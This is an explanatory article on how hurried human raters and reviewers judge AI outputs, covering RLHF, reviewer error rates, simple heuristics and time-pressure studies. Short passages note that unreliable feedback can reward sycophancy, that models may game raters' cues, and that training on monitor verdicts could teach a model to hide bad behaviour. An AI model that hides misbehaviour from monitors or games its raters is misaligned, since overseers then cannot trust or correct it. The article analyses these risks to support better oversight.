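# Quick checks for people judging AI outputs under time pressure

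## What are reviewers of AI outputs asked to judge, and how much time do they have?

Reviewers of AI outputs read what an AI system has produced and decide whether it is right. Some are raters, contractors whom AI developers pay to score chatbot answers, and the developers use the scores to train and evaluate their models. Others review outputs as part of their own work, such as an office worker who checks a drafted letter before sending it or a programmer who approves a change that an AI agent proposes. Reviewers often have only minutes or seconds for a decision, and many know little about the subject of the answer, so they rely on cues. Cues are features of an output that anyone can observe, such as a contradiction between two sentences or a source that does not exist. A heuristic is a rule that uses one or two cues and deliberately ignores other information. Psychologists have found that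 heuristics sometimes do as well as a full analysis. Whether they can do so for AI outputs depends partly on the reviewer's task.

In one such job, a rater has five minutes to judge the last sentence of a chatbot's answer. A user asked, "Are we heading towards an ice age?" and the chatbot answered no, in four sentences about greenhouse gases, heatwaves and rising seas. The last sentence explains that ice ages set in over thousands of years and that the present rapid warming does not fit the start of one. The rater may search the web before labelling the sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed, or not in need of a source.

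The example is a composite drawn from real rating work. The question and answer come from *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google DeepMind and the University of Zurich. The labels are those given to raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. The five minutes come from a fact-checker on Google projects quoted in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group.

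Labelling that sentence is a judgment of correctness, so if one rater picks "accurate" and another "inaccurate", at least one of them is wrong. In a lot of rating work, raters give a preference instead. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes, from leaked documents, how OpenAI's contractors handle a task: they read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. Their instruction guide defines an excellent reply as one that grasps the user's intent, helps accurately, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Accuracy is one of several criteria there, and it is the slow one to assess because a rater can see warmth at a glance but has to look facts up.

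The same answers can rate well on presentation and poorly on content. Bulian and colleagues had raters grade the two separately for answers to climate questions. Of the seven models they tested in autumn 2023, ChatGPT-3.5 ranked first on style, clarity and correct language, but between fourth and last on accuracy, specificity, completeness and the handling of uncertainty. Those models are long out of date, but a hurried rater asked to name one overall favourite could easily have chosen the model that wrote best over the one with the best content.

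### How a rating turns into training

A rater's mistake matters beyond the single answer because ratings are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

1. People rate outputs, commonly by choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score. In the usual set-up, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a probability of one half. If raters prefer A three times out of four, training pushes the gap between the scores towards ln 3, or about 1.1.
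3. The main model writes answers to many new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers. The main model learns from a prediction of what the raters would have chosen.

Suppose that for some kind of question, one answer is right and the other is wrong but reads more smoothly. If raters pick the right answer 75% of the time, a quarter of the ratings are mistakes, but the reward model still scores the right answer 1.1 higher, so training pushes the main model toward right answers. If raters pick the smooth answer 60% of the time, the reward model scores the wrong answer about 0.4 higher. It has predicted the raters' choices accurately, but the main model learns to give wrong answers of that kind. Scattered mistakes mostly average out in RLHF, but errors that raters share do not. Hiring more raters of the same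 sort would not help, because they would only measure the 60% more precisely.

Raters seem to make the same mistakes. In the study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right about 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters had erred independently, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so they must often have misjudged the same sentences. The researchers also warn that unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good, such as giving misleading information or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

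Overseeing a system that is already in use involves much the same reading, but the stakes are different. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for dealing with models that act against their developers' intentions. They distinguish oversight in training, which is meant to shape what a model tends to do, from monitoring after release, which is meant to prevent severe harm if the training has failed. A person who monitors cannot count on mistakes averaging out over thousands of ratings, since a single missed harmful action may do its damage at once. Shah and colleagues also advise caution about using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

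### Counting a reviewer's errors

Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right, is the figure most people reach for first, and taken alone it misleads. Suppose a reviewer goes through 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, with this result:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

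The base rate, meaning the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, is 20%. The reviewer rejects 12 of the 20 wrong outputs, so the detection rate is 60%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, here 8 of 20, or 40%. It always equals one minus the detection rate, and some papers call it the false positive rate. The false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Accuracy is 84%.

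A reviewer who accepted every output without reading it would be 80% accurate but would detect no errors. The careful reviewer's accuracy is only four points higher. That difference understates the benefit of careful review, because only 10% of the outputs the careful reviewer accepts are wrong, compared with 20% under blind acceptance.

A reviewer can also be less accurate than someone who accepts every output. If b is the base rate of wrong outputs, D the detection rate and F the false rejection rate, the reviewer's accuracy is bD + (1 − b)(1 − F). This beats blind acceptance only if D/F is greater than (1 − b)/b. When 20% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. The reviewer in the table is six times as likely. When only 5% are wrong, the ratio must exceed nineteen, and the same reviewer scores 88.5%, against 95%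 for blind acceptance. When half are wrong, the reviewer scores 75% and blind acceptance 50%.

An experiment in which half the answers are wrong shows little about whether reviewers would do better than blind acceptance in a job where errors are rare, unless it reports detection and false rejection rates separately. Accuracy also treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. For a drug dose, accepting a wrong number is plainly worse, and a sensible reviewer would tolerate many needless rejections to catch one more error.

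### Minutes per task

In 2023, raters of Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes to check a response against its sources, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those who answered, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks, and more than half of that group felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because they lacked time, and 33% did so frequently every week. Only 13% said they never received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

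In the interviews, the fact-checker on Google projects described having five minutes for each task, all day, under close monitoring. A former worker at Outlier, a platform for AI training work, described a five-minute target for reading an essay-length answer, grading it and writing feedback. A rater at Telus, another contractor, said that pay stops at the estimated time, so someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task is paid for five.

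The union and its partner recruited respondents through social media and workers' own networks. People with a grievance are more likely to respond, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole workforce. The descriptions of timers are more credible, since they come from people at different firms and match accounts from elsewhere. In *digital boss*, a personal blog, Salomons (2026) describes doing AI training work after a career in government. The software scored performance by the time each task took, and gave the task to someone else if time ran out. Salomons, who used to tell staff to double and triple check their work, calls such limits on work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive".

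In the Google DeepMind study, 475 raters working at their own pace checked an average of 25.2 sentences an hour, or about two minutes and 23 seconds per sentence, including any web search. Jain and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. At this speed, a rater with a five-minute limit could check two sentences. The whole four-sentence answer about the ice age would take nine and a half minutes, and an essay would take far longer. Even at their own pace, the raters got about a quarter of their judgments wrong.

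A rater with five minutes and a long answer has to leave most of it unchecked. Some project designers set rules that limit checking. Bulian and colleagues let their raters consult outside sources briefly but advised them against extensive research. The raters had a relevant education and had passed an admission test, and three of them judged each answer.

### Who rates what in late 2026

People still read and rate everyday conversations in large numbers. Cox reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT prompts, and Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Non-experts also get specialised material to rate. Google once told its contractors to skip any prompt for which they lacked "critical expertise", such as in coding or mathematics, according to Android Authority. In late 2024, Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they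 understood, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. After that, almost the only checks available to those raters were ones that need no subject knowledge.

Much specialist work has gone to paid professionals. Mercor, a company that recruits them for AI developers, told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. These contractors grade a model's attempts at small professional tasks, such as a financial memo or a legal brief, against a rubric, which is a detailed scoring guide. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) reports that experts also write some of these rubrics, which developers use both to teach models and to evaluate their answers. The expert decides once, without a timer, what a good memo has to contain, so whoever grades the memo later has narrower questions to answer.

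The two kinds of work now differ widely in pay. The workers in the union survey reported a median of $15 an hour, while Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that rates for credentialed professionals reach $150 an hour and sometimes more. Pay for expert work also varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compared advertised pay in early December 2026 for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents. The best-paying platform advertised $300 an hour and the worst $24. Advertised rates may differ from what people earn.

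AI models now do part of the rating. Jain and colleagues built an AI rater that searches the web, picks out quotations and gives a verdict on each claim. It was right on 87.7% of their 1,918 test sentences, well above the human raters. Shah and colleagues expect to need such help and do not plan to rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems, because it is hard to supervise something more capable than oneself, especially at a machine's scale and speed.

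Developers want to decide where a machine does the judging. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. The project rules forbid ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). Raters on such a project need quick checks that they can do without AI.

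Non-experts may still be worth keeping in the process. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater in the DeepMind study was least confident, human raters were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Jain and colleagues therefore propose accepting the AI's rating where its confidence is high and sending the remaining sentences to people. Lay raters would then judge fewer but harder sentences, and they were wrong on more than a quarter of these in the study.

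## When can a simple rule beat careful analysis?

Since the 1990s, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd, Ralph Hertwig and their colleagues have argued that a person who judges by one or two cues often does at least as well as one who weighs all the information. They call their view ecological rationality. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of its environment. The environment here is the set of cases a person has to judge, including how often each cue goes with the right answer and how much the cues overlap. A check that works well on one model's answers may therefore be worthless on another's.

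The heuristics in this programme are exact enough to run on a computer. Each specifies what order to check cues in, when to stop, and how to decide. Researchers can therefore run a heuristic and a full statistical analysis on the same cases and count the errors each makes.

### Take-the-best and tallying

Take-the-best is a rule for choosing between two options, which is also what raters do when they pick the better of two answers. In the programme's standard example, a person has to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The person does not know the populations but knows a few facts about each city, such as whether it has a football team in the top league or a site for trade fairs. The rule has four steps:

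1. Start with the cue that has the highest validity.
2. If the cities differ on that cue, choose the one it favours and stop.
3. If they do not differ, go to the next most valid cue and repeat step 2.
4. If the cues run out, guess.

*Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) defines the validity of a cue as C / (C + W), where C is the number of right inferences and W the number of wrong ones, counting only pairs that differ on the cue. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of cities, only one city has a top football team. If that city is the larger one in 80 pairs, the cue has a validity of 0.8 for judging size. Pairs in which both cities or neither has a team are left out, so a cue can be very valid and still seldom help.

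Take-the-best goes through a list of cues in order and decides on the first one that separates the options. If that cue is having a team, and only city A has one, the rule picks A even if every later cue favours B.

Tallying uses every cue but gives them all the same weight. The person counts the cues in favour of each city and picks the city with more. They need to know which city each cue favours, but not which cue is best.

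The usual careful method is multiple regression. It finds the cue weights that best fit past cases with known answers, then adds up the weighted cues for each new case.

### The coronary-care tree

A reviewer who must accept or reject a single output needs a classification rule, such as a fast-and-frugal tree. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, asked one at a time. At least one answer to each question is an exit, meaning it leads straight to a decision. A tree with m questions has m + 1 exits, because the last question has two and each of the others has one.

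The best-known example comes from hospitals, where doctors have to decide whether a patient with chest pain needs a place in the coronary care unit. In an editorial, Hagen (1997), in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, noted that more than half of the patients whom US hospitals admit with chest pain turn out not to have an acute shortage of blood to the heart. The tree has three questions:

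1. Does the heart trace show changes in a stretch called the ST segment? If yes, send the patient to coronary care.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If no, an ordinary monitored bed is enough.
3. If it is, does the patient have any other factor from a short list, such as an earlier heart attack? If yes, choose coronary care, and if no, the ordinary bed.

The tree was a by-product of a failed trial. In *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, Green and Mehr (1997) wanted to reduce needless use of the coronary care unit at a 100-bed rural hospital. In 1984 and 1985, the hospital's family doctors had sent 97 of 108 patients (90%) to the unit, though only 24 (22%) had a heart attack. Green and Mehr gave the doctors cards with a table of probabilities, which a regression formula had produced from seven findings about the patient. For a year, the doctors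 had the cards in alternate weeks. The cards made no difference. Doctors sent 57% of patients to the unit in weeks with the cards and 53% in weeks without them.

However, the share had already dropped from 90% to 56% before the trial began, after Green described the formula at a staff conference. The drop does not seem to have put patients at much risk. During the trial year, 13 of the 15 patients with heart attacks went to coronary care on admission. The doctors Green and Mehr interviewed could not recall the probabilities but could still name the seven findings. Green and Mehr think that the doctors had switched from signs that seem important but predict little to signs that do predict heart disease.

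To see whether such a switch could be enough, Green and Mehr worked out how well two simple rules would have done. One was the tree, and the other was a tally that sent a patient to coronary care if more than two of the seven findings were present. Both did about as well as the regression formula and the doctors. Since the tree and the tally gave similar results, the choice of cues probably mattered more than the method of combining them. Green and Mehr could not rule out other causes of the drop, such as the arrival of new trainee doctors between the two periods.

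Later accounts overstate this evidence for the tree. *The power of simplicity* (Raab and Gigerenzer, 2015) states that the tree led to fewer misses and a better false-alarm rate than either the formula or the doctors. But the 1997 paper reports a tie, and none of its doctors used the tree.

The position of a tree's exits determines which kind of mistake it tends to make. A tree with three questions can have its exits arranged in four ways. One that can send patients to coronary care at the first question misses fewer heart attacks than one that can do so only later, but it also sends more patients there unnecessarily. Similarly, a reviewer who can reject an output at the first question will catch more wrong outputs than one who can reject only later, but will also reject more correct ones.

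A simple rule can raise many false alarms. *Forecasting Postoperative Delirium in Older Adult Patients with Fast-and-Frugal Decision Trees* describes a four-question tree for spotting patients at risk of confusion after surgery. It needed an average of only 1.8 questions per patient and detected 84% of the 99 patients, out of 394, who became delirious. But it flagged 54% of the others, so it was right about only 56% of patients overall. Predicting that nobody would become delirious would have been right 75% of the time. A ward that can easily watch extra patients may still prefer the tree. The researchers also tested the tree on the same patients they used to build it, which tends to make a rule look better than it is.

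### The comparison on 20 data sets

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rules against multiple regression on 20 real data sets. Each task was a choice between two options, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Ten of the sets came from a textbook on regression, which makes it less likely that the researchers picked data to suit simple rules.

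They scored each method twice. In the fitting test, a method could learn from all the answers before it had to reproduce them. In the prediction test, it learned from one part of the data and had to judge cases it had not seen. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages, and guessing would score 50%:

| Method | Cues looked up | Right when fitting | Right when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
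| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (take-the-best with cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was best at reproducing known answers but lost nine points on new cases. The simple rules lost four points each, which put take-the-best and tallying ahead of regression. New cases are the relevant test for a reviewer, because every output they judge is new.

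In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall asking audiences of experienced decision theorists to guess how take-the-best had done compared with regression. The usual guess was five to ten points worse, and nobody expected it to win.

Still, the lead over regression is only three points. The safer conclusion is that people can often ignore two-thirds of the cues without losing accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 51 data sets that helps explain this. In half of the sets, take-the-best was certain to make the same choice as a linear formula in more than 90% of decisions, so neither method could be much more accurate than the other.

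Multiple regression is also a fairly old and simple method to compare against. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best on the city task against a neural network and other machine-learning methods. Take-the-best did as well or better when the methods learned from no more than 40% of the cities, and worse when they learned from more. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, that test favoured the complex methods because it included cities they had already learned from. When Brighton scored the methods only on unseen cities, take-the-best did better than the others at every sample size.

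### Why ignoring information can help

The explanation comes from statistics. Across many cases, the error of any method of prediction has three parts:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias and variance describe a method's predictions when it learns separately from many samples of past cases, all the same size. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of those predictions. Variance measures how much the predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the part that no method could predict.

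A flexible method has low bias because it can fit almost any pattern. But it also fits chance patterns in its sample, so its variance is high. A rigid method may get the pattern somewhat wrong, but it makes nearly the same prediction whatever sample it learns from.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show that a simpler model can predict better than a more flexible one, using daily temperatures in an imaginary town. They set the true yearly pattern as a third-degree curve (one whose highest power is x³), then fitted other curves to samples of 30 noisy readings. A tenth-degree curve can match the true pattern exactly, while a second-degree curve is biased because it cannot have the right shape. The second-degree curve still predicted better, because the tenth-degree curve also fitted the noise in each sample.

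Take-the-best gets its advantage in the same way. Regression has to estimate how every cue relates to the outcome and to every other cue. With few cases, those estimates are unreliable, which makes the weights unreliable too. Take-the-best needs only a rough ranking of the cues, and tallying needs only their directions. Dividing savings equally among funds requires no estimates, so estimation adds no variance. In a test on seven investment problems, equal division ranked first, second and fifth on three measures of success, against 14 methods that used ten years of market data.

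More cases reduce variance but not bias, so with enough data a flexible method should catch up with a simple one and may pass it. Wang and colleagues report simulations in which well-chosen trees beat more elaborate models until those models had learned from about 500 cases. An AI developer can easily collect 500 outputs with known answers, but a rater who seldom hears whether a judgment was right may never get feedback on that many.

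### Where each rule does well

Take-the-best does well when one cue is much better than the rest. Suppose five cues deserve weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The last four add up to 15/16, so even together they cannot outweigh the first. Each later cue also outweighs all the cues after it combined, so take-the-best always agrees with a formula that uses all five weights.

When the cues are independent of each other, an exact test shows whether take-the-best is the optimal rule. A cue with validity v has odds of v / (1 − v). Take-the-best is optimal if each cue's odds are greater than the product of the odds for all the cues below it. For example, cues with validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 have odds of 9, 2.3 and 1.5. The lower two multiply to 3.5, which is less than 9, so the first cue should prevail even when both of the others disagree with it.

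If the validities are 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7, the odds are 4, 3 and 2.3, and the lower two multiply to 7. When those two cues both contradict the best one, they will be right about 64% of the time, so it would be a mistake to stop at the first cue when the cues are this close in quality.

Redundant cues also favour take-the-best. If two cues nearly always agree, the second adds little after the first. For example, if two news articles repeat the same press release, a reviewer who has read one gains almost nothing from the other.

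Tallying suits cases where nobody can estimate well how much weight each cue deserves. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite early work that found three conditions that favour it: the best linear formula explains no more than half of the variation in the outcome, there are ten or fewer past cases for each cue, and the cues correlate with one another.

None of these conditions guarantees that a simple rule will beat its rivals. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested take-the-best in an artificial environment where the cues were independent and their weights fell steeply, so the rule had no bias. It still lost to a variant that ranked each further cue using only the pairs that earlier cues had failed to separate, and that had lower variance in this environment. In another artificial environment, take-the-best beat the variant. The theory of fast-and-frugal trees is less complete, and Wang and colleagues can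 only suppose that the conditions for take-the-best also apply to these trees.

Simple rules can also keep working when the environment changes somewhat. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that the strongest cues usually reflect lasting causes, while weak ones come and go. A rule that uses only the strongest cues therefore loses less accuracy when the weak ones change, though it loses much more if its main cue fails.

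### Who puts the cues in order?

Someone has to work out how valid each cue is before anyone can search the cues in order of validity. The psychologist Michael Dougherty and colleagues raised this objection in 2008. Among 100 cities there are 4,950 pairs, and ranking the cues would mean going through those pairs for every cue, which is not frugal. The coronary-care tree also depended on earlier work, since its cues came from the regression formula, whose makers had picked the seven strongest of 57 candidate predictors.

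The order of the cues also matters. When a computer took them at random in the 20 data sets, the one-cue rule was right 65% of the time, six percentage points below take-the-best and three below regression.

A reviewer's own experience is a poor guide for ranking cues. Suppose one cue has a validity of 0.8 and another 0.7, and a reviewer has seen each tested ten times. The weaker cue will have the better record about 22% of the time, and the two will tie another 18% of the time. After 100 tests of each, the weaker cue would lead only about 4% of the time, but few reviewers get that much feedback.

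One reply is to change the stopping rule. In a version Gigerenzer and Brighton describe, the person stops as soon as two cues favour the same option. This works well when people know little about how valid each cue is and cues take little effort to check, and it depends much less on checking the cues in the right order. Many people seem to use it on unfamiliar problems.

Another reply is that people can learn the order of the cues from others instead of working it out themselves. Wang and colleagues believe people mostly do this, though they acknowledge that nobody has shown how such learning takes place. That gap is a problem for take-the-best as a theory of how minds work, but less so for written instructions, because whoever designs a rating project can measure the cues once, on outputs that experts have checked, and tell the raters where to look first.

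### Ignoring cues or discounting them

Other critics accept that simple rules predict well but disagree about why. Parpart, Jones and Love (2017), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, compared heuristics with models that start from a prior, an assumption about the cues made before seeing any data. The stronger the prior, the more evidence it takes to move the model away from that assumption. Their earlier abstract, *Heuristics as a special case of Bayesian Inference*, reported a proof that such models turn into tallying or take-the-best as their priors become extreme.

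Regression and the heuristics therefore lie at opposite ends of a scale, and a model can lie anywhere between them. In all of the simulations by Parpart and colleagues, models from the middle did best. These models used every cue but discounted what the data seemed to show about each one. Parpart and colleagues conclude that heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions roughly match the environment, not because they are simple.

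This is a serious objection to the stronger claim that ignoring information makes people more accurate. Ignoring some cues may be more accurate than taking all the data at face value, but giving them less weight is more accurate than either. Wang and colleagues, responding to a different attempt to absorb heuristics into a general model, argue that a general model is progress only if it is highly specified. Their argument is weaker against Parpart and colleagues, who specify their priors and show a gain in prediction.

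The objection matters more for software than for people. A program that combines several checks into one score can easily give weak cues less weight, and it probably should. A rater with two minutes cannot carry out Bayesian inference and has to choose between rules that a person can follow, so the table of 20 data sets is still the relevant comparison for that rater. It shows a small gain for the simple rules, and even a small loss could be acceptable given the time they save.

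### What the theory needs from AI outputs

None of the cases so far involved AI outputs. The theory applies to them only if their cues are valid, quick to read and stable.

A cue's validity depends partly on the base rate of wrong outputs. Suppose a warning sign appears in 30% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. If half of all outputs are wrong, 86% of those with the sign are wrong, and rejecting them is sensible. If 20% are wrong, the figure falls to 60%. If only 5% are wrong, it falls to 24%, and a reviewer who rejects every output with the sign will mostly be rejecting right ones. A project therefore has to measure its cues on a sample of the kind of output its reviewers will see, and it has to know which outputs in the sample are wrong. Green and Mehr could use blood tests to confirm which patients had had a heart attack. Checking a long answer on a specialised subject may take an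 expert hours.

Lookup time was not an issue in the 20 data sets, because a computer had every cue available, but a rater needs time to check each one. If a check takes 40 seconds, the 2.4 cues that take-the-best looked up on average take about a minute and a half, while the full 7.7 take just over five minutes, which is too long for a five-minute task. A single check that requires finding and reading a long document could use up the whole five minutes, however valid it is. Experiments with deadlines address the separate question of how reviewers' judgment holds up as time runs short.

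Stability is the hardest condition to meet. Raters' judgments of AI outputs can go back into training, so a model may learn to produce whatever cue they reward, whether or not its answers improve. By contrast, a heart trace does not change because doctors rely on it, and cities do not found football clubs to seem larger. Even when raters' judgments are not used in training, a new version of a model can make different mistakes from the last one. A cue's validity on the old version is then only a guess about its validity on the new one until someone tests it again.

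## What does time pressure do to a reviewer's accuracy?

A computer applied take-the-best and tallying to the 20 data sets without error. The rules' good results there do not show that a hurried person will choose such a rule or apply it correctly.

Mistakes in applying a rule can easily lower accuracy by more than choosing the better rule raises it. Take-the-best was right on 71% of new cases and tallying on 69%. Suppose a hurried rater misapplies take-the-best in 30% of cases, picking the option the rule advises against, and is equally likely to do so whether the rule is right or wrong. The rater's accuracy is then 0.71 × 0.7 + 0.29 × 0.3, or about 58%. If the same rater misapplies tallying in only 5% of cases, their accuracy with it is about 67%.

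### Do hurried people switch to simpler rules?

*When time is money* examines decisions in which delay has a cost. It first reports a computer simulation in which a lexicographic rule, one that works like take-the-best, did very well under this kind of time pressure. The researchers then ran two experiments to test whether people adapt to the pressure.

Rieskamp and Hoffrage (2008), in *Inferences under time pressure*, found that people move towards simpler rules when pressed for time. In three studies, participants looked up information on a computerised board and made an inference. Some had a time limit for each choice, while others lost out if they were slow, much like a rater whose pay stops at the estimated time. Under both kinds of pressure, a lexicographic rule best predicted people's choices when the pressure was high, and a formula that weighted all the information did so when it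 was low.

People seem to use gradually fewer cues as time pressure increases. In *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception*, the model that best described participants used four cues under no time pressure, three under moderate pressure and two under intense pressure. The smaller sets of cues also carried less information.

These results describe the pattern of people's choices but don't show that the choices are good. Someone who looks at one cue and then guesses may make choices that resemble take-the-best more than a weighted formula.

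### Two seconds to apply a rule

In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) told people which rule to use and measured how well they followed it. In each case, participants predicted which of two developing countries would have the higher economic output the following year. The screen showed seven invented economic statistics, with a tick where a country was ahead, a cross where it was behind and an equals sign for a tie.

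The two rules gave opposite answers in every case. In one example, the two most important statistics were tied and the third favoured country A, so the take-the-best answer was A. But B was ahead on four statistics and A on only one, so the tallying answer was B.

Participants first practised on 72 cases, with feedback and a list ranking the statistics by importance. They then did the 72 cases twice more without the list, once at their own pace and once with two seconds per case.

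In the first experiment, the statistics appeared in a new order each time. Someone using take-the-best had to remember which statistic ranked first, find it on the screen, read it and, if it was tied, do the same with the next one. Someone tallying could judge the balance of coloured marks almost at a glance.

The deadline hardly affected tallying, but it sharply reduced how often people followed take-the-best. This difference accounted for 65% of the variation not explained by other effects (partial eta squared = 0.65), and researchers conventionally call a value of 0.14 large. The people using take-the-best were also slower, although their rule needed fewer cues.

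Many participants had trouble with take-the-best before they faced a deadline. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love excluded anyone who scored below 90% in the second half of practice or missed more than 16 deadlines. These criteria removed 26 of the 99 people assigned to take-the-best and one of the 107 assigned to tallying. The conclusions were the same with everyone included.

The hurried participants may have read only the best cue. Under the deadline, a model using only that cue matched their choices more often than chance, but models using two or three cues did not. The best cue settled only a third of the cases, so someone who read only that cue and guessed whenever it didn't settle the case would have followed take-the-best about 67% of the time.

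The second experiment, with 194 new participants, reversed the result. The statistics now always appeared in order of importance, and words such as "better" and "worse" replaced the coloured marks. Take-the-best users could start at the top and read down, while talliers had to read seven lines and count. This time the deadline hurt tallying much more, with an effect size of 0.44.

So the screen layout determined which rule people could apply in a hurry, which helps reconcile the experiment with Rieskamp and Hoffrage's results. People short of time may well turn to their best cue, but they still have to find it. In a shuffled list, they may then have no time to check other cues if the best one isn't enough to decide.

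This experiment can't tell us how many errors a reviewer would miss, because two seconds is much less time than raters get and the experiment measured how well participants followed a rule on invented data. It is more useful as a warning about instructions. A check with three questions may take longer than one with seven if its answers are scattered through a long output.

### Judging headlines in six or seven seconds

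Research on news headlines comes closer to a reviewer's task because participants have to tell true statements from false ones. They usually see one headline at a time and cannot look anything up.

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge each headline twice. Participants had seven seconds, the average reading time in a pre-test, to give their first answer while remembering a pattern of five dots. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked. A comparison group answered only once, with no time limit or memory task. In the main experiment, 1,012 participants each judged 16 political headlines.

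With more time, people believed fewer of the false headlines, while their belief in the true ones stayed about the same. The ratio of the odds of calling a true headline accurate to the odds of calling a false one accurate was about 1.4 times as large in the second answers as in the first (a coefficient of 0.36 on the log-odds scale, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.52). The improvement was similar whether or not a headline suited the participant's politics.

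A hurried first answer can also make a later, unhurried one less accurate. In a pre-test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, people who answered only once, without hurry, told true from false better than people who gave a hurried answer and then reconsidered it. The odds ratio was about 1.3 times as large. With political headlines, Bago and colleagues found this effect only when the headline went against the participant's politics. A project that asks for a snap verdict and then a considered one may therefore get a worse considered verdict than if it had asked only for that one.

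Participants gave their first answer under both a deadline and a memory task, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, used a deadline alone. They gave 760 people 32 headlines, half of them false. About half the participants had six seconds for each judgment, and the others had no limit. Accuracy was 69.6% with the deadline and 72.7% without it.

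Accuracy can fall because people become worse at telling true from false or because they start to say "true" more readily. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two changes. It assumes that each headline produces an impression of truth and that a person says "true" when this impression passes a threshold. Discrimination is the average difference between the impressions that true and false headlines produce. Response bias depends on where the person sets the threshold.

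Sultan and colleagues found that the deadline lowered discrimination from 1.44 to 1.17, measured in standard deviations of the impressions. The estimated drop was 0.26 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.34). Participants leaned towards "false" in both groups, and the difference in bias, 0.05, was too small to distinguish from zero.

For a typical headline that the participant had not seen before, those estimates imply roughly the following error rates:

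| | No limit | Six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines accepted | 13% | 18% |
| True headlines rejected | 37% | 40% |

The deadline was mild, since people in a pilot study took a median of 6.9 seconds with no limit. A limit far below the time people need would probably reduce accuracy more.

A more recent study by Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, tested people outside the laboratory. It sent 110 participants three items from live news feeds a day on their phones for two weeks. Some items were the original headline or a paraphrase, while in others GPT-4 had inserted misinformation. In a random half of cases, the item vanished after seven seconds, but participants could then take as long as they liked to judge it.

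On a five-point scale, people rated false items 0.22 points more accurate when their reading time was short. Ratings of true items did not change significantly. The estimated gap between ratings of true and false items shrank by about a quarter, from 1.09 points to 0.82. Having unlimited time to think did not make up for the short reading time.

The three studies had different results for true headlines. Sultan and colleagues found that haste made people reject more of them, while Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear change. Bago and colleagues compared the hurried answers with those of the separate group and found that belief dropped only for headlines that went against a participant's politics. All three studies found that hurried people were more inclined to believe false headlines, which is usually the more serious mistake for someone overseeing AI outputs.

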